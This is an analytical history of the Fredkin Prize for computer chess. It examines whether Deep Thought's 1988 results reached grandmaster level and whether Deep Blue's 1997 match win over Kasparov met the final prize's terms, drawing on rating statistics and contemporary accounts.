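Deep Thought comfortably exceeded the requirement for the second intermediate prize, a USCF performance rating of at least 2500 over 25 consecutive games. It is harder to say whether it played as well as a FIDE grandmaster, because FIDE's threshold was probably 70 to 100 points higher than the prize's. Based on the evidence, it played at about that higher level, near the bottom of the grandmaster range.

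Hsu claimed in AIList Digest in December 1988 that Deep Thought had performed at about 2660. Hsu (1999) gave the figure as "2650-plus" for the same number of games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Deep Thought*, which cites Berliner's report on the award, adds that the games had to come from human tournaments. Deep Thought's wins over other computers therefore did not count.

### The machine and its makers

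Four of the team's five members described the work two years later in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, an article in Scientific American (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Hsu designed the overall system and the move-generating chip, and Anantharaman wrote most of the software that controlled the search. Campbell looked after the opening book and part of the evaluation software. Nowatzyk devised a method for setting the evaluation's 120 or so weights automatically, using 900 games by masters to find the weights that best explained why a strong player had chosen one move over the alternatives. The article does not describe the role of the fifth member, Mike Browne, who was not a co-author.

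The team built Deep Thought with about $5,000 from Hsu's adviser, H. T. Kung. It searched about 750,000 positions a second, roughly six times as many as Hitech. In *The Pentagon Plays Chess*, Lawson (1989) wrote in The Spectator that Berliner headed the project and that the Pentagon had paid for all of it. The makers contradicted the first claim, writing that no faculty member working on computer chess was connected with the team. The second claim was exaggerated, but the Pentagon's research agency did fund the fabrication of the chips.

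### The record from May to November 1988

Deep Thought started with a tie for second place at the Fredkin Masters Open in May 1988. The chessgames.com page *Deep Thought (Computer)* lists six games from Pittsburgh that year, with four wins, a draw and a loss. These may well be the six rounds of that tournament, because 4.5 points would fit a tie for second, but the list gives only the city, not the event.

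At the U.S. Open in August, the machine scored 8.5 out of 12 and tied for eighteenth place. Berliner wrote that hardware and software bugs had marred its performance. It still beat Igor Ivanov, the usual winner of the annual prize for results on the American tournament circuit, in only 29 moves, but it lost to the grandmaster Lev Alburt in 61. Hsu blamed that loss on a bug that made the machine throw away a draw by repetition, which a player can claim when the same position occurs three times.

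The Alburt game should still count against Deep Thought, because a rating measures how a player performs at the board and a bug makes a program weaker. The bug also made little difference to the claim to grandmaster level. Turning one loss into a draw over 25 games adds only 400/25, or 16 points, by the rough formula for performance ratings. The problems continued after 1988. In May 1990, Hsu explained that he had not entered Deep Thought in a Dutch tournament because the existing version was "obsolete, 2-year old, bug-ridden."

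Deep Thought attracted the most attention for its result at the Software Toolworks Championship in Long Beach, California, over the Thanksgiving weekend. It scored 6.5 out of 8 and tied with Tony Miles, who took the $10,000 first prize. It beat Bent Larsen, Alex Fishbein, Jeremy Silman, Alexandre Lesiege and two others, drew with Vincent McCambridge and lost to the grandmaster Walter Browne in 36 moves. It also finished ahead of Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, or left him in its wake, as Lawson put it, but the two never played each other.

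A performance rating of 2745 from that score implies that Deep Thought's opponents had an average rating of about 2490 on the American scale, or about 2390 to 2420 on the FIDE scale by Hsu's estimate of the gap between the two. The typical opponent was therefore close to international master strength, and Deep Thought's performance rating was high because it scored 81 per cent against such players.

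Hsu claimed the win over Larsen as a first only for regular tournaments because a computer had already beaten a grandmaster at blitz. According to his 1999 article, that first happened in 1977, in a format where each player has five minutes for the whole game and even the best players make simple mistakes.

Accounts differ on how strong Larsen was by then. The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) ranked him 96th in the world, while Rocks put him in the top 50 in *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a February 1989 column in a New Zealand newspaper. Hsu recalled that Larsen had been in the top ten only a few years earlier. Larsen's FIDE rating was 2560, about 200 points below Kasparov's but well above the grandmaster threshold.

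### How much was a performance of 2660 worth?

Elo's table gives a standard deviation of 56.6 points for 25 games, and the logistic curve gives a slightly larger one. If Deep Thought scored 70 per cent in its 25 games and drew a fifth of them, the standard deviation of a single result is 0.4 of a point, and the standard error of the average over 25 games is 0.4/5, or 0.08. At a score of 70 per cent, each rating point changes the expected score by about 0.0012, so the standard error is about 66 rating points (0.08/0.0012). With no draws at the same score, it would be 76 points, and against equal opposition with 30 per cent of games drawn, it would be 58. Errors in the opponents' ratings add very little, because they largely cancel over 25 games.

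A performance of 2660, with a standard error of 66 points, is about 2.4 standard errors above the 2500 that the prize required. A machine with a true strength of exactly 2500 would do that well in a given set of 25 games less than 1% of the time.

However, the rule did not specify which 25 games. Deep Thought had played 42 rated games by mid-December, which contain 18 runs of 25 consecutive games, and only one run had to pass. Neighbouring runs share 24 games, so they are far from 18 independent chances, but having a choice of runs still favours the player. If a player's strength is constant, the best of the 18 runs will on average be about 0.8 of a standard error, or about 50 points, above the player's true strength. For a player with a true strength of 2450, the choice of run raises the chance of passing from about one in five to more than two in five.

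Hsu did not say whether the run of games behind his 2660 figure was the machine's best or its latest. The announcement did not list the games, so nobody can repeat the calculation from it. The run probably ended with the eight games at Long Beach. If so, the other 17 must have averaged about 2620, and the prize claim would have held even without Long Beach, the machine's most successful weekend of the year.

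Deep Thought's early games were probably weaker. After Long Beach its USCF rating was 2551, more than 100 points below its performance over the 25 games, which suggests that older results were lowering the rating. Either luck or improvements to the machine could explain the difference. Deep Thought reached its full search speed only in August 1988, and Hsu and colleagues wrote that its performance rating since then had exceeded 2600. To the extent that the machine had improved, it was fair to exclude the early games, and the 50-point correction is too large.

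Converting the rating to FIDE's scale makes the result look less secure. Subtracting Hsu's 70 to 100 points from 2660 leaves a FIDE equivalent of 2560 to 2590, above the grandmaster threshold of 2500. Subtracting another 50 points for the choice of run leaves 2510 to 2540, which exceeds the threshold by less than one standard error.

The next table shows how often machines of three strengths would have produced a performance rating of 2660 or better. It assumes constant strength, independent games and a standard error of 66 points.

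| True strength, USCF | Meaning | Chance on a fixed run of 25 games | Chance on the best run from 42 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 | The prize's threshold | Under 1% | About 3% |
| 2570 | FIDE 2500, if the gap is 70 points | About 9% | About 25% |
| 2600 | FIDE 2500, if the gap is 100 points | About 18% | About 40% |

So Deep Thought is unlikely to have passed the Fredkin condition by luck. But a machine right at FIDE's grandmaster threshold could plausibly have performed at 2660 by luck, particularly if the gap between the rating scales was near the top of Hsu's range.

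Hsu's rival, Berliner, provides some support for the top of the range. Berliner (1990), in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*, converted a FIDE performance of 2592 by Hitech into about 2690 on the American scale, a gap of 98 points. He was writing a year and a half later and, like Hsu, did not explain the figure. He also had less reason than Hsu to be cautious, since a wide gap made Hitech's American number look larger.

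### Objections to the grandmaster label

Deep Thought had met only three grandmasters by the time of the claim, an obvious weakness in its record. It beat Larsen and lost to Alburt and Walter Browne. If no games were drawn, a player exactly as strong as his opponents would score one point or less in three games half the time, so these results were too few to settle the question. Most of the evidence came from games against weaker players.

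Rating systems are meant to work with this kind of evidence. If a program scores 81 per cent against players rated 2490, the Elo formula predicts its score against players rated 2600. That prediction can fail for a computer if grandmasters know how to exploit weaknesses that international masters miss. Hitech's poor score against the American top 50 suggested that this could happen.

Deep Thought's later results were better. By the summer of 1990, according to Hsu and colleagues, it had scored 50 per cent in ten games against grandmasters at tournament time limits. If those ten include the three from 1988, it scored 4 points in the other seven. Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) mentions one more win from this period, over the American grandmaster Robert Byrne. A rating estimated from ten games still has an error of about 90 points, but an ordinary grandmaster would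 be expected to make an even score. Deep Thought lost both its games with Kasparov in October 1989, but almost any grandmaster would have been expected to lose them too.

Another objection is that the opponents did not yet know how to play against the machine. In *Henceforward*, a column in The Spectator, Keene (1988) traced Larsen's defeat to his 27th move. Larsen had a sound position and could have made it safer with a quiet king move, but he became impatient and attacked on the kingside. In the complications that followed, the machine twice delayed an obvious capture until the right moment, and Larsen resigned on move 43. Rocks likewise wrote that Larsen had tried to beat Deep Thought at its own game.

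Lawson, who had not played a tournament game for ten years, also played Deep Thought himself, with half an hour each on the clock. He chose an unusual third move to take it out of its opening book, and it responded with two strategic mistakes. He had a winning position by move 32, but went wrong in time trouble and ran out of time on move 44, in a position that was probably already lost. He concluded that the masters who had lost to Deep Thought had arrogantly played their normal, sharp chess against it.

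This was one fast game, and Lawson lost it, but it shows an unevenness that a single rating can hide. Deep Thought was much stronger in tactical positions than in quiet ones, while a human grandmaster's strength is usually more even. Its makers said it "sees far but notices little". Its results therefore depended on the kind of game its opponents allowed.

Hitech's history suggests that novelty can inflate a machine's results. Hitech reached a rating of 2359 in July 1986, and Berliner wrote in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* that much of the rise came from opponents who played carelessly against it and threw away won positions. Hitech then needed two more years and better chess knowledge to gain another 46 points. Deep Thought qualified for its prize when it was six months old, when such an effect should be largest.

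If novelty had accounted for much of Deep Thought's success, however, its results should have become worse as players studied its games. Its record against international masters barely changed. It scored 6 out of 7 in 1988 and had reached 12 out of 14 (86 per cent) by mid-1990, which means it also scored 6 out of 7 in the later games. In 1989 it also played David Levy, who had won his 1984 match with Cray Blitz by exploiting the typical weaknesses of computers, although Hsu considered the two about equal in strength. Levy's advice to Lawson before the telephone game was to "do nothing, but do it very well". According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Thought beat Levy in all four games. Knowing how to play against computers was clearly no longer enough, but Levy was an international master, so the match does not show how a well-prepared grandmaster would have fared.

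Deep Thought's USCF rating is harder to reconcile with a true strength of 2660. It was 2551 after Long Beach and 2552 in the summer of 1990, but a 2660 player who competed regularly should have kept gaining points. Deep Thought may have had few chances to do so. Berliner complained in May 1990 that all but three or four important American tournaments were closed to computers. Its makers claimed only that 2552 was in the bottom half of the grandmaster range. On Hsu's conversion, 2552 equals just 2450 to 2480 on FIDE's scale, but the makers' description still makes sense if the range means the ratings grandmasters actually had, since some had fallen well below 2500.

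Deep Thought also had no FIDE rating or title, and could not have earned either, because FIDE did not rate computers. Anyone who wanted a FIDE figure for a machine had to calculate it from the opponents' ratings, as Berliner did for Hitech, or convert it from the American scale. The conversion adds about 30 points of uncertainty to any comparison with human grandmasters, but this does not affect the prize, which required neither a FIDE rating nor a title.

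### Hitech and Arnold Denker

Hitech beat a grandmaster two months before the Larsen game. According to Berliner, the television chess host Shelby Lyman organised a four-game match in New York from 22 to 25 September 1988 because programs had so few chances to play titled opponents. Hitech, by then the first computer senior master, was rated 2407. Its opponent, Arnold Denker, was a grandmaster and former American champion rated 2410. With ratings this close, each should have scored about 2 points, but Hitech won 3.5–0.5.

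Denker played cautiously and drew the first game. In the second, he defended a difficult position until it was drawn, then blundered. He blundered again in the third. Hitech won the last game in 23 moves after sacrificing a bishop. Denker said the machine had given him "a real trimming".

Hitech's score of 3.5 out of 4 against Denker, who was rated 2410, is a performance of about 2750 on the logistic curve, practically the same as Deep Thought's 2745 at Long Beach. But Hitech's actual strength was far below that level, and its rating was still only 2413 in May 1990. Four games are too few for a reliable figure, and all four were against one man, who was playing less actively than when he earned his title. Denker and Deep Thought had tied at the U.S. Open.

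The match shows why beating a grandmaster would have been a poor condition for the prize. Denker was a grandmaster by title, but his rating was 90 points below the prize's threshold. Hitech could beat him decisively and still be some way from performing at 2500 over 25 games.

Hitech had another remarkable result in May 1990 at the Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where computers played against people. It scored 5 out of 6, beating David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951, and drawing with the grandmaster Jeroen Piket. Berliner put its performance at about 2690, which was 277 points above its rating, but six games were too few to win the prize under the 25-game rule.

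The tournament also led Berliner and Hsu to argue publicly about why machines played well. Berliner credited Hitech's progress to chess knowledge, pointing out that its rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 without any increase in speed. Hsu replied that Hitech's rating of 2413 was roughly what he would expect from its speed alone, and that Deep Thought might be no better if it ran as slowly.

Hsu's argument allows a separate estimate of Deep Thought's strength. He assumed that a six-fold change in speed was worth about 200 rating points to an academic machine, a relation programmers had first noticed in the 1970s. Deep Thought was 6.25 times as fast as Hitech, which was rated 2413, so it would be about 205 points stronger, or about 2620. This estimate ignores every other difference between the two machines, and Hsu may have had Deep Thought's own results in mind when he made the assumption.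 Still, it is close to the 2610 left after subtracting 50 points from the prize performance. Hsu added that Deep Thought had beaten Hitech decisively in all three of their games.

### "International master status"

AAAI's phrase "international master status" is a defensible description of the prize's threshold, which was equivalent to only 2400 to 2430 on FIDE's scale. But it understates the strength of Deep Thought, whose performance of 2660 was well above that level.

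The conversion probably doesn't explain where the phrase came from. Somebody at AAAI would have had to know about the gap between the two scales, apply it to the threshold and publish the result without mentioning it. AAAI's text was not that careful elsewhere, since it dated Belle's master rating to 1981. People close to the award described it differently. In 1999 Hsu called it a prize for "Grandmaster-level performance", and the caption to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Thought team with Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1988), a photograph he donated, uses the same phrase.

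A slip is more likely, because the award was usually called the Fredkin Intermediate Prize, and "intermediate" is easily confused with "international". Master, international master and world champion also look like natural steps to anyone who knows chess titles but not the rules of the prize. The Chessprogramming wiki repeats the phrase in its account of the prize, although its page on Deep Thought gives the correct 25-game condition. The version in Mental Floss, a win over an international master, may be a further garbling of the same words.

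### 1988 or 1989?

When Hsu announced the claim, only two weeks of 1988 were left and the USCF had not yet certified the games. He later gave 1988 as the year the team won, and the museum dates its photograph of the five winners to the same year. If 1988 is right, the foundation must have made the award in the second half of December.

*Deep Thought Receives the Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1989) appeared in the first issue of the ICCA Journal's new volume, and Berliner's report in AI Magazine followed in June. These publication dates may explain why the Chessprogramming wiki gives 1989 as the year of the award. The team may also have celebrated in December and received the money in the new year. Either way, the achievement itself dates from 1988, and the date of the award is uncertain only by weeks or at most a few months.

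## Did Deep Blue's 1997 match meet the terms of the final prize?

Deep Blue met every publicly known condition for the $100,000 prize, although the terms "official competition" and "world champion" needed some interpretation. It beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 over six games at normal tournament speed. Of Kasparov's complaints, only his suspicion that a person had chosen some of the machine's moves would have disqualified it if true, and he offered no proof. The prize did not require showing that Deep Blue was the stronger player, which six games were too few to do.

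### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

The prize was probably not at stake when Kasparov won both his games against Deep Thought in 1989. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes the contest as a two-game, fast-play match, so even a win for the machine would hardly have counted as winning a regulation match.

Hsu, Campbell and Anantharaman moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990, and Joe Hoane replaced Anantharaman soon afterwards. Their next machine, Deep Thought 2, beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993. Hsu announced in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* (June 1995) that IBM had accepted an invitation from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) to play Kasparov. The match would be six games at "regular time control" in Philadelphia, as part of the ACM's fiftieth anniversary.

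Deep Blue was barely ready for its February 1996 match. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) recall in *Deep Blue* that the first chips arrived in September 1995 with a number of faults, and that the corrected ones arrived only in January 1996. The full machine played its first game under tournament conditions against the world champion.

Deep Blue won the first game, on 10 February 1996. No computer had beaten a world champion at tournament speed before. Kasparov then studied its play for weaknesses, won three of the other five games and drew two. The score was 2–2 after four games, and he won the match 4–2.

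The single win did not earn the prize because, as Mental Floss explains, Deep Blue needed to win the match. This requirement was sensible because the losing side often wins a game. A player with a one-in-six chance of winning any given game will win at least one game in a six-game match about two times in three.

Campbell and colleagues spent most of the next 15 months on Deep Blue's evaluation function, which scores positions. The new chips recognised more than 8,000 features, up from about 6,400, and the team more than doubled the number of chips to 480. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined the project full-time in August 1996. He had beaten a small version of the machine 2–0 before the Philadelphia match, which did much to convince the team he would be a good consultant.

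### The six games of May 1997

The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. The game dates and lengths below come from Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, and the descriptions follow Schaeffer and Plaat.

| Game | Date | Deep Blue's colour | Deep Blue's result | Moves | Course of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | Black | Loss | 45 | Kasparov gave up material for a better position and won with his advancing pawns |
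| 2 | 4 May | White | Win | 45 | Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov in a closed position, and he resigned when he could have drawn |
| 3 | 6 May | Black | Draw | 48 | Kasparov had the better position but sacrificed a pawn and never came close to winning |
| 4 | 7 May | White | Draw | 56 | Kasparov missed at least one win in the endgame |
| 5 | 10 May | Black | Draw | 49 | Kasparov had the advantage, but Deep Blue forced a draw by perpetual check |
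| 6 | 11 May | White | Win | 19 | Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move |

Perpetual check is an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape, which makes the game a draw. Kasparov had the same option at the end of game 2 but did not see it. Chess players on the internet soon found it, and his helpers told him the next day. Chessprogramming Wiki calls the final position only "possibly drawn", a more cautious judgment than Schaeffer and Plaat's.

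If either game 2 or game 6 had been a draw, with the other results unchanged, the match would have ended 3–3, and Deep Blue would not have defeated the champion.

There are two explanations for the mistake in game 6. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had reversed the order of two moves, playing a pawn move before the bishop move that should come first. An essay in the Washington Examiner also blamed a lapse of memory. Kasparov later said, as quoted by Chessprogramming Wiki, that he knew the pawn move invited a strong knight sacrifice. He expected Deep Blue to retreat the knight instead, because he believed that computers did not give up a piece unless they had calculated a concrete gain. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight at once, and he concluded that its grandmaster advisers had put the move into its opening book.

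If Kasparov was right, people had prepared the most important move of the final game, but this kind of human help would not disqualify a program. Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought all used opening books, human players memorise openings too, and Deep Blue still had to win the position that followed.

### An official match against the champion?

In 1981 AI Magazine described the requirement as victory in "official competition". Later accounts, including the one by Campbell and colleagues, refer to a "regulation match". The 1997 contest easily fits the second phrase. It had six games, and *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives the average time allowed as three minutes a move, which matches the usual limit in serious tournaments of 40 moves in two hours. Title matches traditionally had 24 games, but no known version of the terms sets a minimum length.

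It is less clear whether the match was "official". According to the same article, it took place under the auspices of the ACM, a society for computer scientists and not a chess federation. FIDE's *New York Sports Commission Endorses Man vs Machine* announced Kasparov's later match with the program Deep Junior as the first such championship approved by both FIDE and the international computer games association, so the Deep Blue match cannot have had the approval of both.

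A serious match with published rules and the backing of a recognised scientific society seems a fairer test of what Fredkin wanted than a chess federation's approval. If "official" meant that a federation had to approve the match, the award to Deep Blue's makers would be doubtful, but chess officials would also have had a veto over a prize for computer science. They might have used it as the American and English draughts federations did when they refused to sanction a championship match between Marion Tinsley and the program Chinook, because they did not want a computer to play for a human title (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996, *CHINOOK*).

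Some newspapers reported a stricter condition, that the computer had to win the world championship itself. Deep Blue would not have met it, because Kasparov's title was not at stake and Deep Blue had not qualified to play for it. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that IBM had bought the right to play him, bypassing the Candidates' matches through which human challengers qualify.

Kasparov's status as world champion is also debatable. In 1993 he and his challenger, Nigel Short, left FIDE and played their title match under a new organisation, the Professional Chess Association. FIDE stripped Kasparov of its title and arranged a match for the vacant title, which Anatoly Karpov won and still held in May 1997. The 1980 offer and the 1991 rules both predate the split, when there was only one world champion.

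The case for accepting Kasparov as world champion is the stronger one, though a judge reading the phrase literally could have argued that it still meant FIDE's champion, Karpov, and that Deep Blue's win did not qualify. Kasparov had taken the title from Karpov in 1985, had never lost it in a match, and had since defended it against Short and Viswanathan Anand. In 1997 his rating reached 2820, his highest so far. A win over Karpov would have satisfied the wording, but many people would then have asked why Deep Blue had not played the stronger player.

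The organisers of the award assumed that Kasparov was the world champion. AAAI described Deep Blue as the first machine to beat "the world chess champion" and did not mention the split. Schaeffer and Plaat also called Kasparov the champion and named Karpov only among the other top grandmasters Deep Blue had yet to face.

### Kasparov's complaints

Kasparov's most serious complaint concerned game 2. After the third game, he suggested to the audience that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. He thought only the world's best players could find the quiet bishop move 37.Be4, and he asked how a machine capable of it could then miss an easy draw. He repeated the accusation at the press conference after the last game.

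If he was right, Deep Blue's makers should not have received the prize, whatever the rules said about human help, because a program that needs a grandmaster to choose its moves has not won on its own.

Schaeffer and Plaat, who were not part of the IBM team, thought that both moves had an ordinary explanation. Deep Blue normally spent about three minutes on a move but took roughly 15 over the bishop move. Its first choice was a queen move that won material. As it searched further, it rated the queen move lower because Kasparov would get good play in return. It then looked for an alternative and found the bishop move, which kept the material without giving him that play. Deep Blue could search deeply enough to calculate all of this, but the perpetual check at the end of the game was slightly too deep. They added that Kasparov had missed the draw too, so it was perhaps not so easy to find.

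This explanation fits the game well because it accounts for a brilliant move and a blunder by the same player, which would be hard to explain if a grandmaster had been in charge throughout. It does not rule out help with a single move, and Schaeffer and Plaat were reasoning from how such programs work in general. Murray Campbell was livid at the suggestion of human help and IBM also took it badly, but their reactions are not evidence either way.

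The machine's logs, which record its analysis at each move, would have been better evidence. Kasparov asked for them and complained in Time two weeks after the match that he had still not received the complete printouts. IBM's reluctance made the suspicion harder to dispel. The log of game 2 was available by June 2003, when members of a computer chess forum were discussing it. But a log from the accused party is weaker evidence than a neutral observer beside the machine during play would have provided.

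Kasparov's own remarks also weaken the charge. In the same Time article, he praised Deep Blue's play in game 2 as a possible revolution in computer science that could earn the team a Nobel Prize. The team would not deserve such a prize if a grandmaster had secretly helped the computer.

Kasparov's other complaints were about fairness. IBM owned Deep Blue, sponsored the match, controlled the site, and paid all the supposedly impartial people involved. Schaeffer and Plaat accepted this as a legitimate concern but stressed that they did not doubt the officials' integrity. They also noted that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. He described a hostile atmosphere, but the public was mostly on his side, and some of the audience booed the IBM team after game 5. Kasparov conceded in Time that he had agreed to the conditions and that this was his own fault.

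No known wording of the rules requires a neutral organiser or equal access to earlier games. If the rules had required these, the sponsor's control of the venue or Kasparov's lack of games to study could have affected the award. Kasparov was at an unusual disadvantage because Deep Blue's makers could study everything he had published or played, while he knew very little about the rebuilt machine. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country giving exhibitions, but the full machine had not played in public since Philadelphia. A human challenger would have had a long record of recent games.

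The match rules also allowed IBM's team to alter the program between games, and critics were discussing this "tweaking" on the internet within two days of the match. The known condition for the second intermediate prize had not required the program to stay unchanged over 25 games, so it would have been odd to require this for the final prize, though a strict reader of the terms might object that no single program had played all six games. Human players also adjust between games with outside help, and Kasparov's team included the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian.

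IBM's refusal of a rematch could not affect the award, because the condition was to win one match. Kasparov had challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days that autumn, with all the money going to the winner. He wanted an independent organiser and, beforehand, the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played with his representative watching. IBM declined, and Deep Blue never competed again, which left researchers without further evidence of how well it played.

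After IBM refused a rematch in 1997, Hsu later tried to arrange one himself. He left IBM in October 1999, and Gasch (1999), in *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft*, reported from a talk a few days later that Hsu was looking for private money to develop a chess card for an ordinary PC. Hsu hoped to hold the match in 2001 or 2002 and rated his chances at better than 50 per cent. By January 2000 he had given up hope. He published an open letter saying that Kasparov had in effect backed down, according to the chess column *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (2000).

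### Was Deep Blue the stronger player?

Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6, or 58.3 per cent. Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating lead that corresponds to this score:

lead = 400 × log10(3.5 / 2.5) = 400 × 0.146 = 58 points

The uncertainty follows from the spread of the results. In order, Deep Blue scored 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation of these six numbers is 0.344, so the standard error of their average is 0.344/√6, or 0.140 of a point per game. To convert this into rating points, we need to know how much one rating point changes the expected score:

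change in expected score per rating point = (ln 10 / 400) × 0.583 × 0.417 = 0.0014

standard error of the lead = 0.140 / 0.0014 = 100 points

The estimate therefore puts Deep Blue 58 rating points above Kasparov, with a standard error of about 100 and a 95 per cent interval from about 140 points below him to about 255 above. For someone with no earlier opinion, the match would make it about 72 per cent likely that Deep Blue was stronger. But there was good reason to expect Kasparov to be stronger, because he was the highest-rated player in the world and had won his match against the previous version of the machine by two points.

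The same uncertainty appears in matches between equals, which usually have a winner. If two equally strong players draw half their games and win a quarter each, each will win a six-game match 39 per cent of the time, and they will tie 23 per cent of the time.

It would take about 70 games for a 58-point lead to be two standard errors above zero. The ten-game rematch Kasparov proposed would have had a standard error of about 78 points, little better than that of the match he lost.

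Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat the games as independent. Kasparov wrote that game 2 had left a scar in his memory and kept him from concentrating as usual afterwards. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he looked beaten after game 4, although the score was level. A player in that state may perform below strength for several games in a row, and the results then contain less information than the same number of independent games would. Keeping one's nerve is part of match chess, so Deep Blue's win is no less valid, but it is a poor measure of Kasparov's normal strength.

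Experts who watched the games were also reluctant to call Deep Blue the better player. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who commented on the match, wrote that Kasparov was poorly prepared and did not understand the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov had planned for a typical computer, avoiding early conflict and waiting for it to make positional mistakes. He also chose openings that he rarely played. Most of these experts had expected him to win, so they may have been too ready to excuse the result, but the missed draw in game 2 and the missed win in game 4 support their judgements.

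Kasparov led 6.5–5.5 over the 12 games of the 1996 and 1997 matches, which would put Deep Blue about 29 rating points behind him. But its makers rebuilt the machine between the matches, and a weaker version played the 1996 games, so the combined score does not settle the question.

The two match scores alone do not establish that Deep Blue improved between 1996 and 1997. The 4–2 defeat implies that it was 120 rating points weaker than Kasparov in 1996, and the later win implies that it was 58 points stronger in 1997. That is a gain of 178 points, with a standard error of about 155.

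The quality of Deep Blue's moves is better evidence of improvement. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, it made fewer and less serious errors than in 1996. In Peterson (1997), *Silicon Champions of the Game*, Hans Berliner called its performance "truly marvelous" and said it was almost certainly due to something other than depth of search. Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata, writing alongside Seirawan, reached a similar conclusion. They argued that a machine twice as fast can look only a fraction of a turn further ahead, so most of the improvement must have come from better chess knowledge.

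### The award in Providence

Carnegie Mellon's $100,000 prize, from the Fredkin Foundation, went to three of the people who had built Deep Blue. It was small compared with the New York match's $1.1 million prize fund, which included $700,000 for the winner. IBM valued its free publicity at $500 million.

Hsu, Campbell and Hoane received the prize on 29 July 1997 at AAAI's conference in Providence, Rhode Island, 11 weeks after the last game. An equal split would have given each about $33,300. A photograph in the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue Team receiving Fredkin prize* (1997) shows the three men at the presentation. Peterson credited the award to the whole research team under its manager, Chung-Jen Tan, but AAAI's list of recipients did not include Tan, Benjamin or Jerry Brody, another IBM member of the team.

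Fredkin told reporters that he had never doubted a computer would eventually beat a reigning champion. "The question has always been when," he said. The winners were surprised by how much the match had worried people around the world. Hsu acknowledged that some were apprehensive about the future, but said that a computer is a tool and that its victory was "not a bad thing". Kasparov did not attend, and GameSpot's *Deep Blue Team Wins, Again* reported that he had declined the invitation because he would be on vacation.

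The ceremony also honoured people who had worked on earlier machines. Carnegie Mellon sponsored the Allen Newell Research Excellence Medals, named after AAAI's first president. Besides the Deep Blue team, AAAI's programme listed these recipients:

| Machine or program | Medallists |
|---|---|
| MacHack VI | Richard Greenblatt |
| CHESS 4.7 | David Slate, Lawrence Atkin |
| Belle | Ken Thompson, Joe Condon |
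| Hitech | Hans Berliner, Carl Ebeling, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell |
| Deep Thought | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell, Thomas Anantharaman, Andreas Nowatzyk, Mike Browne |

Campbell is the only person who was on the Hitech, Deep Thought and Deep Blue teams. The makers of Cray Blitz are not among the medalists, although their program beat Belle on its way to winning the 1983 world computer championship. AAAI said the medals recognized earlier work that had ultimately led to Deep Blue's success. Thompson and Condon clearly qualified by that standard, because the chips in Deep Thought and Deep Blue used a move generator derived from Belle's. Cray Blitz ran on a general-purpose supercomputer and had less direct influence on the design of IBM's machine.

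One member of each team then joined a panel to discuss what their machines had contributed and what, if anything, remained to be done in computer chess.

Some early news reports of the award were inaccurate. GameSpot, relying on the Associated Press, wrote that the prize was for the first computer to beat a grandmaster. A Carnegie Mellon team would have won it on those terms in 1988, when Hitech beat Denker and Deep Thought beat Larsen. The Los Angeles Times called the May match Kasparov's "only chess defeat", presumably meaning the only match he had lost, since he had already lost many individual games, including one to Deep Blue the year before.

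## Who forecast the three stages, and could the last have been dated from the first two?

Nobody can score the 1980 offer as a forecast, because it set a condition for winning but no date. Fredkin would have kept his promise whether a machine had won in 1985 or in 2050. The size of the award doesn't show when he expected a win either, because Carnegie Mellon kept the capital and spent only the interest, so a long wait cost the foundation nothing extra. He told reporters in 1997 that the question had always been when, but that belief did not include a date.

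Other people did name dates, and most of them missed by at least three years. The first two stages were not a reliable guide either. A straight line drawn through them at the end of 1988 reaches the world champion's rating between 1991 and 1995, depending on which ratings are used, but Deep Blue did not win its match until May 1997.

### Opinions without a date

Some well-placed observers gave no specific date. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at the 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player. Six years later Thompson (1990), in his preface to the book *Computers, Chess, and Cognition*, wrote that the goal was "in sight". The book's editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, added in their foreword that it might still take "a few years" to defeat Kasparov.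 That phrase fits 1992 and 1997 about equally well, so the forecast cannot be scored for accuracy.

Marsland and Björnsson wrote in *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (1997) that programs would inevitably outsmart the strongest humans "one day". They were writing shortly before the New York match, when a date would have been easiest to give. The table below omits these opinions. It also omits Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1957 prediction that a computer would be champion within ten years, because it predates the prize.

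### The dated forecasts

The earliest forecasts about the prize itself appeared in Kristof's newspaper article of August 1982. Hans Berliner said that a computer would certainly win it before the end of the century and guessed about 1990. Robert Hyatt of Cray Blitz thought it would probably happen within 20 years. The grandmaster Edmar Mednis said that one never would. He argued that progress in chess gets harder near the top, just as a person who can run a mile in four minutes cannot therefore run it in two.

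David Levy, the international master known for his wagers against computers, made a forecast just after Kasparov had become champion. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) extended a graph of programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and projected that they would reach the champion's level in 1994.

According to Hsu and colleagues, Kasparov answered "No way" when asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He was wrong within the year. Hitech beat Arnold Denker in September, and Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen in November.

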